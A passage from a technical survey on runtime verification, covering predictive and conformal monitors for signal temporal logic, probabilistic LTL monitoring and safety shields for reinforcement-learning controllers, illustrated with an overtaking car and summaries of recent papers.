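| 4 (better brakes) | 2 | 4.5 seconds | "violated" comes half a second too early |

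Checking whether the behaviour fits the model can reveal that the model allows too little, but not that it allows too much. In the previous section, a driver braked after 4 seconds and was 3 metres ahead a second later. Under the 2 m/s² model, the lead at that moment can't be less than 4 metres, so the monitor would reject the trace. If the driver had braked less hard, the error could have gone unnoticed. On the wet road, nothing the driver does can expose the error, because gentle braking fits a model that also allows stronger braking.

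A conclusive verdict from a predictive monitor is therefore less final than one from LTL3. In *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability*, Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues (2024) use a fourth verdict, "out-of-model", and prove that later observations can change "true" or "false" only to this one. One of their rules requires an event a within 10 time units and forbids an event b for 20. Without a model, the monitor can't report "true" until time 20. If it assumes that b never occurs within 10 time units after an a, it can report "true" as soon as an a occurs at time 10, provided that no b has occurred before. If b then occurs at time 15, the system has broken the rule and the verdict was wrong. The monitor changes the verdict to "out-of-model", but someone may already have relied on "true".

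A loose model avoids such mistakes but may settle nothing. Take the driver from the previous section again, who is 6 metres behind at 8 seconds, 10 metres behind at 9 and 14 metres behind at 10. Suppose the model contains only an upper limit on how fast the car can gain. The monitor can report "satisfied" once the car can no longer get more than 5 metres ahead in the time left:

| Fastest possible gain in m/s | 20 | 10 | 5 |
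|---|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" at | 10 seconds | 9 seconds | 8 seconds |

A limit of 20 m/s gives no advantage, because the rule ends at 10 seconds. Cimatti and colleagues prove that narrowing the assumption never turns a conclusive verdict back into "?", but the assumption can be too narrow. With a limit of 3 m/s, the monitor would reject this drive at the first sample after the start, because the car gained 4 metres in the first second.

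## What can be concluded when the future is only probable?

At 3 seconds the car in the example is 3 metres behind, and the driver can brake or keep gaining. A model of the brakes allows both, so a predictive monitor reports "?". But recordings of other drivers in the same position may show that most of them drop back. A monitor can use such recordings if it reports what will probably happen.

### From every continuation to most of them

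The verdict "true" requires every continuation to satisfy the rule. A probabilistic monitor instead estimates the probability that the actual continuation will satisfy it. If 70 out of 100 drivers in this position drop back, the monitor can report 0.7 where LTL3 reports "?".

Even a probability of 1 is weaker than a verdict of "true". Suppose a borrower returns a book with a probability of one half each day. The chance that the book is still out after n days is 1/2^n, so the borrower will return it some day with probability 1. But there is still a possible continuation in which the book never comes back, so the LTL3 verdict remains "?".

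The probability is hard to obtain. A program can calculate it from a complete probabilistic model, but only for a restricted class of systems. It can also simulate many continuations from the present state, but a monitor would have to repeat the simulations at every step. Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi (2022), in *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes*, therefore train a neural network in advance to predict the robustness from the current state. The network is fast but makes mistakes, so a monitor also needs a bound on their size.

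### Measuring the predictor's mistakes

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictor's past errors into a bound on its next one. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, apply it to STL as follows:

1. Choose the rule, the moment of the prediction and an acceptable failure probability δ. For the car, take □[0,10](d ≤ 5), 3 seconds and δ = 0.1.
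2. Train a predictor on recorded drives. It reads the first 3 seconds of a drive and predicts the rest.
3. Take n other recorded drives, the calibration runs. For each one, calculate the robustness of the predicted drive and subtract the robustness of the real one. The result is the overestimate, which is positive if the prediction was too optimistic.
4. Sort the overestimates and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it C.
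5. On a new drive, conclude that the true robustness is at least the prediction minus C. This conclusion is correct with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

With n = 99 and δ = 0.1, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so C is the 90th smallest of the 99 overestimates. Suppose C is 3 metres. If the predicted robustness of a new drive is 6 metres, the true value is probably at least 3 metres, and the monitor can report "satisfied" 7 seconds before the rule ends. If the prediction is 2 metres, the bound is −1 metre and the monitor can't rule out a violation.

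This works because, if the new drive is of the same kind as the others, its still unknown overestimate is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked from smallest to largest with the 99 old ones. The probability that it takes one of the first 90 places, and so is no larger than C, is therefore 90/100. Statisticians call the condition on the overestimates exchangeability. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023) define it in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* as all orderings of the values being equally likely.

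The bound holds even if the predictor is bad, but a bad predictor has large overestimates, which make C large and the bound useless. The method needs enough calibration runs for C to be finite. With 8 runs and δ = 0.1, the position is ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there is no ninth overestimate, so C is infinite. In general, n must be at least 1/δ − 1, which is 9 runs for δ = 10%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

### An aircraft and a car in a bend

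Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 fighter during a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground. The rule required the aircraft to stay at or above 750 metres for the next 200 time steps, or 2 seconds. They trained a neural network on 1,520 flights, calibrated it on 5,680 and tested it on 100, with δ = 0.05. The overestimate stayed within C on 96 of the test flights, close to the intended 95%, and the monitor never cleared a flight that went on to break the rule.

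Lindemann and colleagues also tried an indirect method, which bounds the error in the predicted altitude at each future step and then calculates the worst robustness within those bounds. All 200 bounds must hold together, so each may fail with a probability of at most 0.05/200 = 0.00025, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. Even with 5,680 runs, the formula picks the largest calibration error at every step. The indirect method was therefore more conservative than the direct one, but it can show which part of a long rule is at risk.

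A test on a simulated car in a long left-hand bend used two learned controllers, with only 200 calibration runs for each, and applied the direct method alone. One rule limited how far the car could stray from the centre of its lane. In 100 test drives with each controller, the monitor wrongly cleared one drive with the first and none with the second.

### When the interval contains zero

The bound described so far is only a lower bound on the robustness, so the monitor can report "satisfied" but never "violated". It needs an interval to report both. The 2022 method of Cairoli and colleagues trains a network to predict two quantiles of the robustness, for example the values below which 5% and 95% of the possible futures fall. To correct these predictions, the program measures how far the true robustness lies outside the predicted interval in each calibration run, with a negative distance if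 it lies inside. It picks one of these distances by the same formula as before and moves both ends of the interval outwards by that amount, or inwards if the amount is negative. If the network predicts −2 to 6 metres and the correction is 1 metre, the monitor uses −3 to 7 metres.

If the whole interval is above zero, the drive will probably satisfy the rule. If the whole interval is below zero, the drive will probably violate it. Cairoli and colleagues label the state uncertain if the interval contains zero. This label, unlike the "?" of the robust satisfaction interval, means only that the data are not enough to predict the outcome at the chosen confidence level. Accepting a higher error rate narrows the interval and leaves fewer states uncertain.

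The monitor also gives conclusive verdicts earlier, but they are no longer final. It may report "satisfied" at 3 seconds and have to withdraw that verdict at 4, which breaks the maxim of impartiality that Bauer and colleagues proposed.

### A car that may pass or drop back

In the example, robustness is −20 in one likely future, where the car keeps gaining 4 metres a second, and 2 in the other, where the driver brakes after 4 seconds.

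Suppose that 69 of the 99 calibration drivers drop back and 30 pass, and that the predictor always predicts that a driver will drop back, with a robustness of 2. It overestimates robustness by at most 1 metre for the drivers who drop back and by 22 metres for those who pass. The 90th smallest overestimate is 22, so the lower bound is 2 − 22 = −20, and the monitor cannot reach a verdict. With δ = 0.4, it would use the 60th smallest overestimate, get a bound of at least 1 and report "satisfied" at 60% confidence. Predicting the average of the two futures would not help, because no driver follows that average.

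Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, compute a separate robustness interval for each kind of future. They train a diffusion model, the type used in image generators, to produce many possible trajectories from the current state. A classifier sorts these into modes, such as turning left, turning right or going straight, and the program then predicts and calibrates an interval for each mode. For the car, this might give −22 to −18 for passing and 1 to 3 for dropping back, instead of a single interval from −22 to 3.

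They used 3,000 trajectories for training, 600 starting states for calibration and 200 for testing, and aimed for 90% coverage in every mode. The table compares the average width of the single interval with the total width of the separate ones.

| Task and rule | Single interval | Separate intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Signal must settle at the highest of three levels | 23.20 | 10.80 |
| Car must not turn right at a crossroads | 15.37 | 7.42 |
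| Car must keep its distance from another car | 10.02 | 11.86 |
| Both crossroads rules, plus distance from a pedestrian | 15.03 | 8.46 |
| Robot must avoid obstacles in a room | 1.09 | infinite |

Separate intervals help when the modes differ in whether they break the rule. Every test drive satisfied the rule on keeping distance from the other car, and for that rule the separate intervals were 18% wider in total. The robot rarely took two of its four routes, so those routes had too few calibration runs to give a finite interval. The paper reports that every mode reached the desired coverage, but its figures include 86.6% for one mode of the distance rule and 86.2% for one of the robot's routes.

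Each interval is conditional on a mode of behaviour. If the car turns right, for example, its robustness will probably lie within a given range. This helps a planner that can choose between turning right and going straight. It is less useful for judging another driver's overtaking, because the mode almost determines the verdict. We already know that a driver who passes on the right will break the rule, but the monitor still needs the probability that this driver will pass.

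### What the 90 per cent refers to

The 90% guarantee is an average over drives, so it does not mean that a particular overtaking manoeuvre has a 10% chance of going wrong. Suppose four in five drivers are cautious, and the bound holds for 97.5% of them but for only 60% of the aggressive ones. The average is 0.8 × 97.5 + 0.2 × 60 = 90%, yet the bound fails for two in five aggressive drivers.

The 90% guarantee holds on average over possible sets of calibration runs, so the coverage of a particular C depends on which runs the engineers happened to collect. With 99 runs and δ = 0.1, the share of future drives that C covers typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. Lindemann and colleagues note that, strictly, every new test would need a new calibration set, but one large set is good enough in practice. For their 5,680 flights, the typical difference is about 0.3 points.

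When violations are rare, a monitor can meet a probabilistic guarantee and still miss all of them. If drivers overtake on the right in 40 of 1,000 drives, a monitor that always reports "satisfied" is correct 96% of the time. A guarantee with δ = 0.1 allows an average of 100 wrong bounds per 1,000 drives, so the monitor could miss all 40 violations. With δ = 0.001, it could miss one on average, but that guarantee requires at least 999 calibration runs.

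The effect appears in real traffic data. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) built monitors that receive only small images and have to infer distances and speeds from them. They tested these on 567 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a developer of self-driving cars, with δ = 0.1. One rule held at 96% of all moments. When one of the monitors certified a moment as safe under this rule, it was right 98.5% of the time, but it also certified 31.9% of the moments that broke the rule.

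There is no guarantee about what share of "safe" verdicts are correct, either. Lindemann and colleagues state that a drive whose prediction exceeds C satisfies the rule with probability at least 1 − δ, but their proof limits only how often the monitor errs over *all* drives. With δ = 0.1, if the monitor clears 200 of 1,000 drives, up to 100 of those 200 could be violations. Hoxha and colleagues tested another rule on the Waymo data. An older type of monitor they used for comparison certified only 0.1% of moments as safe, and about a quarter of those verdicts were wrong.

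### Looking more than once

Lindemann and colleagues fix the time of the prediction in advance, but a monitor in a car makes a new prediction at every sample. If it makes ten, each with a failure probability of 10%, the probabilities add up to 100% in the worst case, and the combined guarantee is vacuous. If the errors were independent, all ten bounds would hold in only 0.9^10 ≈ 35% of drives. In practice, successive errors tend to occur together, so the true figure is higher but hard to calculate.

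Engineers can allow each of the ten predictions a failure probability of 1%, or they can calibrate on the largest error in each calibration run. Hoxha and colleagues call the second option episode-wise calibration and compare it with random-time calibration, which uses the error at one random moment of each run. An episode-wise bound has a 90% probability of holding at every moment of a new run, while a random-time bound has a 90% probability of holding at one moment picked at random.

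Their main simulation has a robot crossing a junction among three pedestrians. The monitor watches images of 64 × 64 pixels, and its rules concern the last few time steps, so it has to judge what the images show, not what will happen next. The researchers used 5,000 runs for training, 1,000 for calibration and 500 for testing. The robot in fact always kept enough space in front of it, so an ideal monitor would certify every moment:

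| Space ahead during the last | Random-time: error bound | Random-time: moments certified | Episode-wise: error bound | Episode-wise: moments certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.33 | 98.9% | 5.78 | 54.2% |
| 4 steps | 0.39 | 96.7% | 5.82 | 49.8% |
| 16 steps | 0.56 | 87.4% | 5.61 | 36.5% |

The stronger guarantee makes the error bound 10 to 18 times larger, and the monitor then withholds its approval about half the time or more. The weaker guarantee, which comes from random-time calibration, allows errors to cluster at the moments that matter most. For example, the monitor could err in 10 of the 100 steps in every run, always when a pedestrian comes close. The same limitation applies to a driver about to overtake on the right, because that is not a random moment of the drive.

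The figures in the table come from a monitor that directly predicts the smallest distance over the whole period. A second design predicts the current distance at each step, stores the results and combines them. Its bound must cover the worst of the stored errors, as in the indirect method. For 16 steps, this raises the random-time bound from 0.56 to 2.25. The second design is easier to train, however, and on the Waymo data it gave the smaller episode-wise bound for this rule.

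### When behaviour changes after calibration

Conformal prediction assumes that new drives resemble the calibration runs. A monitor calibrated in summer may fail on icy roads, and a shield can by itself make new drives differ from the calibration runs.

Suppose engineers calibrate on drives without a shield and then install one that brakes whenever the predicted robustness is too low. A drive with a predicted robustness of −20 now ends up with 2, which is still above the lower bound but exceeds the upper end of a two-sided interval. Drivers may also come to rely on the shield and approach faster, and the predictor could then overestimate robustness by more than it did in any calibration run.

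The engineers can calibrate again with the shield switched on, but the new runs won't show which of the drivers it stopped would have dropped back anyway. And if the new C makes the shield brake at different times, it also changes the drives that C depends on.

Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, put a conformal shield on a learned policy for the throttle of a simulated F-16. The aircraft has to stay close to its target speed during the last seconds of a one-minute flight. They calibrated a simple predictor of the next airspeed on undisturbed flights of the policy without a shield. During the test flights, the shield picked throttle settings for which even the worst speed in the predicted interval would satisfy the rule, if there were any. They flew 20 flights under each of four conditions, with stricter limits and larger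 disturbances each time:

| Flights that satisfied the rule, of 20 | Policy alone | With a limit on throttle changes | With the conformal shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mild disturbance | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Moderate disturbance | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Strong disturbance | 12 | 15 | 19 |

The shield seems to have helped, although its lead over the simple limit in the last row is only four flights. Beirami and Islam interpret this as a strong probabilistic guarantee under changed conditions, which overstates the result. Both the shield and the disturbances made the test flights unlike the calibration flights. Even without these differences, each one-step prediction could fail with a probability of 30%, and the shield looked six steps ahead, so the failure probabilities add up to far more than 100%.

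One known remedy enlarges C by an amount that depends on how far the new conditions may differ from the old. Another weights the calibration runs differently. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses weights for a related task, learning STL rules from data. If wet roads make up 10% of the calibration runs but 50% of the new drives, each wet run counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times and each dry run 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 times. Weighting corrects for a different mix of conditions, but not for a shield that makes the same start lead to a different end.

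The conditions also change when a pedestrian or another car comes into view. Cairoli and colleagues' 2025 monitor responds by simulating what the new road user might do and updating its calibration set. The new guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the simulation is.

### A growing confidence where LTL3 stays open

The STL methods above need a time limit in the rule, because the true robustness of a calibration run can't be calculated without one. They therefore can't be used for the library rule without a deadline, whose LTL3 verdict is always "?". *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) reports that the same is true of 43 of 97 formulas taken from a collection of common software requirements.

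Fischer's monitor gives a prediction for such rules, along with a measure of confidence. It assumes that the system is a Markov chain with finitely many states: from each state it moves to the next with fixed probabilities that depend only on the present state. The monitor doesn't know the chain or its size. It sees each state the system visits, and it knows a number p such that every possible transition has at least probability p. It then works like this:

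1. Record every state and transition so far, together with the state of an automaton for the rule. Take the observed frequencies as the transition probabilities. Fischer proves that no other chain makes the observed trace more likely.
2. If the latest state is new, report "?".
3. Otherwise, find the set of states that this chain would go on visiting for ever. There is exactly one such set, and the chain satisfies the rule with a probability of either 1 or 0. Report "true" or "false" accordingly.
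4. Count how often the system has left each state in that set, and let m be the smallest count. The confidence is (1/(1 − p))^m.

The last step is to account for an exit from the set that the system might have but has not used yet. If there is one, the system takes it with probability at least p each time it is in the right state. The chance of missing it m times in a row is therefore at most (1 − p)^m, and the confidence is the inverse of this bound.

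For the library, let n be a day without a loan and l a day with a book out, and let p = 0.1. These two states are enough to follow the idea, so the table leaves out the automaton:

| Trace | Prediction | m | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| n l | ? | – | – |
| n l l | false | 1 | 1.11 |
| n l l l | false | 2 | 1.23 |
| n l l l n | true | 1 | 1.11 |
| n l l l n l | true | 2 | 1.23 |

On the second day of the first loan, the monitor predicts that the book will never come back, because it has not yet observed a return. After one return, it predicts that returns will continue, even while the next book is out. The confidence passes 100 when m reaches 44. With p = 0.01, m must reach 459.

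Fischer proves that, with probability 1, the prediction is correct from some moment on and the confidence then grows without limit, but nobody can tell from the trace when that moment has come. A confidence of 100 means that the most likely chain makes the trace at least 100 times as probable as any chain in which the prediction could be wrong, which is not the same as 99% certainty. Turning this ratio into a probability would require knowing how common each chain is, and Fischer considers that inappropriate for designed systems. The confidence also depends on the number p. If p is too high, the confidence is too high, and without any lower limit the confidence could never rise above 1.

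In a small experiment, Fischer used the monitor to estimate the share of an artificial system's runs that satisfy a rule. The correct share was about 58%. Stopping each run once the confidence reached 100 gave better estimates than giving every run the same length, but only when the sets of recurring states were small. With large sets, each run needed so many steps that the budget covered too few runs.

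These assumptions fit a driver poorly, because a decision to brake or pass is not a visible state. For example, we can treat the four states of the overtaking monitor as the chain, with p = 0.1. The car enters state C, alongside, at sample 3 and is still there at samples 4 and 5. A car that stays alongside forever breaks no rule, so the prediction is "true", with a confidence of 1.11 at sample 4 and 1.23 at sample 5. At sample 6 the car is in front, and the verdict is "false".

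## When must a shield step in?

The monitors described so far only report verdicts, but a shield also blocks or replaces the policy's actions. To prevent the overtaking in the example, the shield has to brake by 4 seconds, the point of no return. Until then, even a predictive monitor reports "?".

### A game against the other vehicle

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, give the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if the car is parked and lethal at high speed. To find such lost states in advance, engineers treat the drive as a game. In each turn the agent, here the car, chooses an action, and the environment, here the other vehicle, chooses a response. The environment wins if the game ever reaches an unsafe state, and the agent wins if it never does. A program solves the game backwards:

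1. Mark every unsafe state as lost.
2. Mark a state as lost if, whatever the agent does there, some response leads to a lost state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing. The remaining states are the winning region, from which the agent can avoid a violation for ever.
4. In each state of the winning region, allow exactly the actions after which every response leaves the game inside the region.

For the overtaking rule, the program tracks the four-state monitor's current state along with the car's lead and speed, and treats state D, "overtaken on the right", as unsafe. The method therefore needs a rule with bad prefixes. The library rule without a deadline has none, so a shield of this kind would never block anything under that rule.

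Suppose the car chooses an action once a second, gains 4 m/s and can reduce its own speed by 2 m/s every second. The table shows the largest lead, in metres, that the program has not marked as lost after each round:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other vehicle holds its speed | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other vehicle may slow by 1 m/s every second | 5 | 1.5 | −1 | −2.5 | −3 |

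The limits settle at 1 and −3 metres, which match the braking distances of 4 and 8 metres from the section on predictive monitors. But the game also covers the other vehicle's choices, which Yu and colleagues' equation could not represent.

The next table shows the shield's decisions if the other vehicle holds its speed and the car can also accelerate by 2 m/s every second:

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
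|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in metres | −11 | −7 | −3 | 1 |
| May the car accelerate? | yes | no | no | no |
| May it hold its speed? | yes | yes | yes | no |
| May it brake fully? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Monitor's verdict | ? | ? | ? | ? |

At sample 2 the car is still 7 metres behind, but the shield blocks acceleration. After one second of acceleration, the car would be 2 metres behind and gaining at 6 m/s. Even with full braking from then on, it would end up 7 metres ahead.

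The monitor reports "?" at all four samples because a lawful continuation still exists. The shield instead checks whether, after each possible action, the agent could still be sure of obeying the rule. At sample 4, the agent could be sure of this if it braked, but not if it held its speed.

### Blocking or replacing

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software library with two kinds of shield for policies that learn by trial and error. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of permitted actions before it chooses. At sample 3 the list would be "hold" and "brake". Pre-shields work only with learning algorithms that accept such a list. A post-shield lets the policy choose freely and replaces a forbidden choice, so it would turn "hold" into "brake" at sample 4. The user decides whether the replacement is a fixed action such as braking, the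 permitted action with the lowest risk, or the permitted action that the policy rates highest.

Shields should also interfere as little as possible. In the game, this means that the shield disables an action only if allowing it would make it impossible to guarantee safety. Cano and colleagues point out that a winning strategy that permits as much as possible has this property. But waiting this long to step in makes the drive uncomfortable. A driver who started braking at sample 3 would need only 1 m/s², but the shield lets the car hold its speed there and then has to brake at the full 2 m/s² one second later.

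The shield can judge each action separately because any sequence of permitted actions stays inside the winning region, but it needs enough information about the past. If its sensors report only positions, it has to calculate speeds and accelerations from successive readings. Cano and colleagues prove that the latest k positions are necessary and sufficient for a shield that enforces a rule about the k-th derivative of position. For a speed limit, the shield needs only the present position, which it compares with each possible next one. For an acceleration limit, it needs the last two positions.

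### Allowing for delay

If the brakes respond half a second after the shield's order, the car gains another 4 × 0.5 = 2 metres before it starts to slow. The latest lead at which the order still helps is therefore

5 − v²/(2a) − v × 0.5 = 5 − 4 − 2 = −1 metre.

| Event | Time in seconds | Lead in metres | Verdict without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest useful order, with the delay | 3.5 | −1 | ? |
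| Point of no return, where full braking must start | 4 | 1 | ? |
| Lead exceeds the limit | just after 5 | just over 5 | violated |

The shield must act while the car is still behind the other vehicle's midpoint, a second and a half before the monitor without a model detects anything. A shield that acts only once a second must give the order at sample 3, because an order at sample 4 would take effect at 4.5 seconds and leave the car 7 metres ahead.

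Information can arrive late too. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) build shields that receive the state of the game a few steps late. Such a shield uses the last observed state and the agent's actions since then to work out every state the game may have reached, and it allows an action only if that action is safe in all of them.

How much this delay matters depends on how unpredictable the environment is. If the other vehicle is certain to hold its speed, the shield can calculate the present lead exactly and need not brake any earlier. If the other vehicle may slow by 1 m/s every second, then after half a second without new information the car may be gaining 4.5 m/s instead of 4. It then needs 4.5²/2 ≈ 10.1 metres to stop gaining, not 8, and the shield has to brake at about 2.4 seconds instead of 3.

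A program could solve the delayed game by treating every combination of state and pending actions as a new state, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the delay. Cano Córdoba and colleagues increase the delay one step at a time. A state that is lost with a short delay is also lost with a longer one, so the program can drop it before the next round.

The shields were tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, after its standard driver was made more reckless. In one scenario, two cars approach a junction without traffic lights, and the shield controls only one of them. The scenario is modelled as a game with half-second steps, in which each car can accelerate, brake or coast. With no delay, the shielded car braked continuously until it was out of danger. With longer delays, the shield braked earlier, then repeatedly released the brake and braked again, because it prepared for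 a worst case that often did not happen. The shields prevented a collision in every scenario tested.

In a second scenario, pedestrians can walk up to 1 metre in any direction in each time step. The car must not exceed 2 m/s within 5 metres of a pedestrian who is nearer the crossing than the car is. Longer delays again made the shield brake earlier. Computing the shield took 0.8 seconds with no delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three time steps.

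These shields are safe only if the model allows for everything the real cars can do. Cano Córdoba and colleagues deliberately overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking to compensate for dividing positions and speeds into discrete steps. Even so, the pedestrian game occasionally reached a state with no permitted action, which a correct model would have ruled out. No violation followed, but the safety proof did not apply at those moments.

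### Allowing a little risk

If there were even a small chance of the brakes failing completely, no state in which the car is close behind another would be in the winning region, so the shield would have to keep the car far back. Many shields therefore allow some risk. Pranger and Könighofer's library calculates the probability that an action leads to a violation if the policy behaves as safely as possible afterwards. It permits the action if this risk is at most a set threshold, for example 5% within the next 15 steps. If no action meets the threshold, it permits the least risky ones.

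A limit on the risk of each action doesn't limit the risk of a whole drive. Suppose full braking at the last moment is too weak on 5% of attempts. With a threshold of 5%, the shield lets the driver wait until the last moment every time, because each calculation assumes the driver will be careful from then on. If the driver does this ten times, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

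Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, study shields that limit the probability of a violation over the whole run. MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are models in which each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. One would like such a shield to have two properties:

- It is safe, so that every policy stays within the limit once the shield is in place.
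- It is permissive, so that it never changes a policy that would stay within the limit anyway.

With a limit of zero, the shield from the game has both properties. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model with only five states in which no shield has both.

The same proof works with drivers. Suppose that half of all drives involve a lorry and half involve a car, and that a driver may overtake on the right in at most half of all drives. One driver overtakes only lorries and another overtakes only cars, so both stay within the limit. A third overtakes both and exceeds it. When a driver is about to overtake a lorry, the shield has no information about what this driver would have done behind a car. If it intervenes, it disturbs the driver who overtakes only lorries. If it doesn't, it has to intervene behind cars to stop the third driver, and then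 it disturbs the one who overtakes only cars.

Heck and colleagues describe several ways to give up part of one property. An optimistic shield calculates risk as if the policy would have behaved perfectly in situations that did not arise, and intervenes once the risk taken so far exceeds the limit. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it would let the third driver overtake everything, because overtaking lorries alone uses exactly the permitted 50%, as does overtaking cars alone. A pessimistic shield calculates risk as if the policy would have behaved as badly as possible in the other situations. It is safe, but it would stop all three drivers.

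A less restrictive safe shield can allow one fixed exception, such as overtaking lorries but not cars. Heck and colleagues build such shields from recorded choices. Their program starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions. It then adds one recorded choice at a time and keeps it if even the worst policy that the shield permits would stay within the limit. The result depends on the order, since adding lorries first rules out cars. The program can also update the shield between drives, but it must not do so during one. Otherwise each drive would start with no exceptions and allow whichever vehicle came first, and the third driver could again overtake everything.

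They compared the shields in four simulations with a policy that ignores safety and a limit of 20%. The table shows the probability of a bad outcome, with the share of the policy's actions that the shield allowed in brackets:

| Simulation | No shield | Only the safest actions | Step-by-step threshold | Built from recorded choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 12.5% | 0% (2%) | 12.5% (74%) | 12.5% (97%) |
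| Power management | 47.9% | 0% (77%) | 47.9% (100%) | 9.7% (91%) |
| Drone delivery | 24.0% | 0% (21%) | 24.0% (100%) | 20.0% (66%) |
| Drone delivery, larger model | 91.2% | 0% (16%) | 13.9% (92%) | 20.0% (74%) |

The step-by-step threshold failed to enforce the limit in two of the four simulations, where it blocked nothing. In the larger drone task, it did better than the new shield on both counts, but nothing guaranteed that result in advance.

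### When the probabilities are estimates

All these calculations assume that engineers know the probabilities, but usually they have to estimate them from tests. Suppose full braking has worked in all of 100 tests. The observed failure rate is zero, but a standard 95% confidence interval, the Clopper–Pearson interval, extends up to 3.6%. A shield that has to keep the risk below 1% can't rely on these brakes until they have passed nearly 370 tests without a failure.

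*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses the worst-case probabilities within such intervals. Its shield also gives the policy a violation budget, which is the probability of a violation it is still allowed. At every step, the policy chooses an action and assigns a budget to each possible next state. The average of these budgets under the worst-case probabilities must not exceed the current budget, and each state's budget must at least cover the risk that is unavoidable from that state.

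If the overall budget is 50%, the driver who overtakes only lorries would declare a budget of 100% behind lorries and 0% behind cars. These average 50%, so the shield permits the policy. The driver who overtakes only cars would declare the opposite. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their shield permits only safe policies and doesn't exclude the best safe ones. This does not contradict the impossibility proof, because the policy must now specify in advance what it will do in situations that may not arise. If the share of lorries is known only to lie between 40% and 60%, the budget behind lorries can be at most 0.5/0.6 ≈ 83%, so the driver must stay behind about one lorry in six.

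The method must also rule out outcomes that never occurred in the tests. No number of tests can show that an outcome is impossible, so engineers must either know which outcomes can occur or assume a minimum probability for each possible outcome.

In simulated tasks that included media streaming and Pacman, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. When samples were few, a shield that used the observed frequencies often missed the required level of safety. The robust shield met that level but earned lower rewards at first, and in some cases there were too few samples to construct one. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, so the support for the guarantee comes mainly from the proof. The guarantee holds only with the same confidence as the intervals, which was 95% in these tests.

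### Looking far enough ahead

Solving a game takes a model and a lot of computation, so many systems instead predict the next few seconds and check the prediction against the rules. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how this can fail. A car is overtaking a long lorry on the left and approaches a no-overtaking sign, where their rule requires it to be in the rightmost lane. The car plans only 2 seconds ahead, so every plan obeys the rule until the sign is 2 seconds away. By then the car may have no room to finish overtaking or to drop back, which makes a violation unavoidable.

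Suppose the car is travelling at 25 m/s and must gain another 20 metres on the lorry before it can move back in. At a relative speed of 4 m/s this takes 5 seconds, during which the car covers 125 metres. A 2-second horizon covers only the first 50 metres.

Huang and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate how well a car will obey the rule in the long run from its present position, and their planner uses this estimate to choose between manoeuvres. They took 100 scenes from recordings of German motorways and added a no-overtaking sign to each. In the scene they show, an ordinary planner starts avoiding the left lane 50 metres before the sign, while the network's estimate starts to fall at about 70 metres. The estimate falls earlier in the left lane than in the right, which makes sense because a car on the left needs more time to move over.

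An extra 20 metres would not help the car in the calculation above. The comparison also favours the network, because it receives the distance to the sign from 100 metres away, while the ordinary planner detects the sign at 50 metres. The paper presents maps of the estimates as evidence and doesn't report how many violations the new planner prevented.

An early version of the shield in *EvoPlan*, a planning system for robots (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026), had a similar problem. The shield predicts the result of each possible action. If the policy's action would break an STL rule and a collision is close, the shield substitutes the action with the highest robustness. The early version judged closeness only by the predicted clearance in front of the robot at the next step, so it was not triggered by a person approaching from the side who would cross the robot's path two to five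 steps later. Such crossings accounted for 65% of the remaining collisions.

The current version uses the smallest clearance in any direction over the next five steps. Nukapotula and colleagues changed the direction and the horizon together, consider the direction the critical part, and give no results for the two versions side by side. They do compare the current shield with no shield, over 1,839 simulated walks among people for each of two policies:

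| Policy | Shield | Reached the goal | Ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by reinforcement learning | off | 58.7% | 38.1% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | on | 57.6% | 18.5% |
| Simpler imitation of it | off | 32.1% | 30.1% |
| Simpler imitation of it | on | 32.7% | 5.2% |

Crossings remain the main weakness. In a separate run with the first policy, the shield reduced the number of collisions where the robot walked into someone in front of it from 241 to 44, but it reduced crossing collisions only from 455 to 297.

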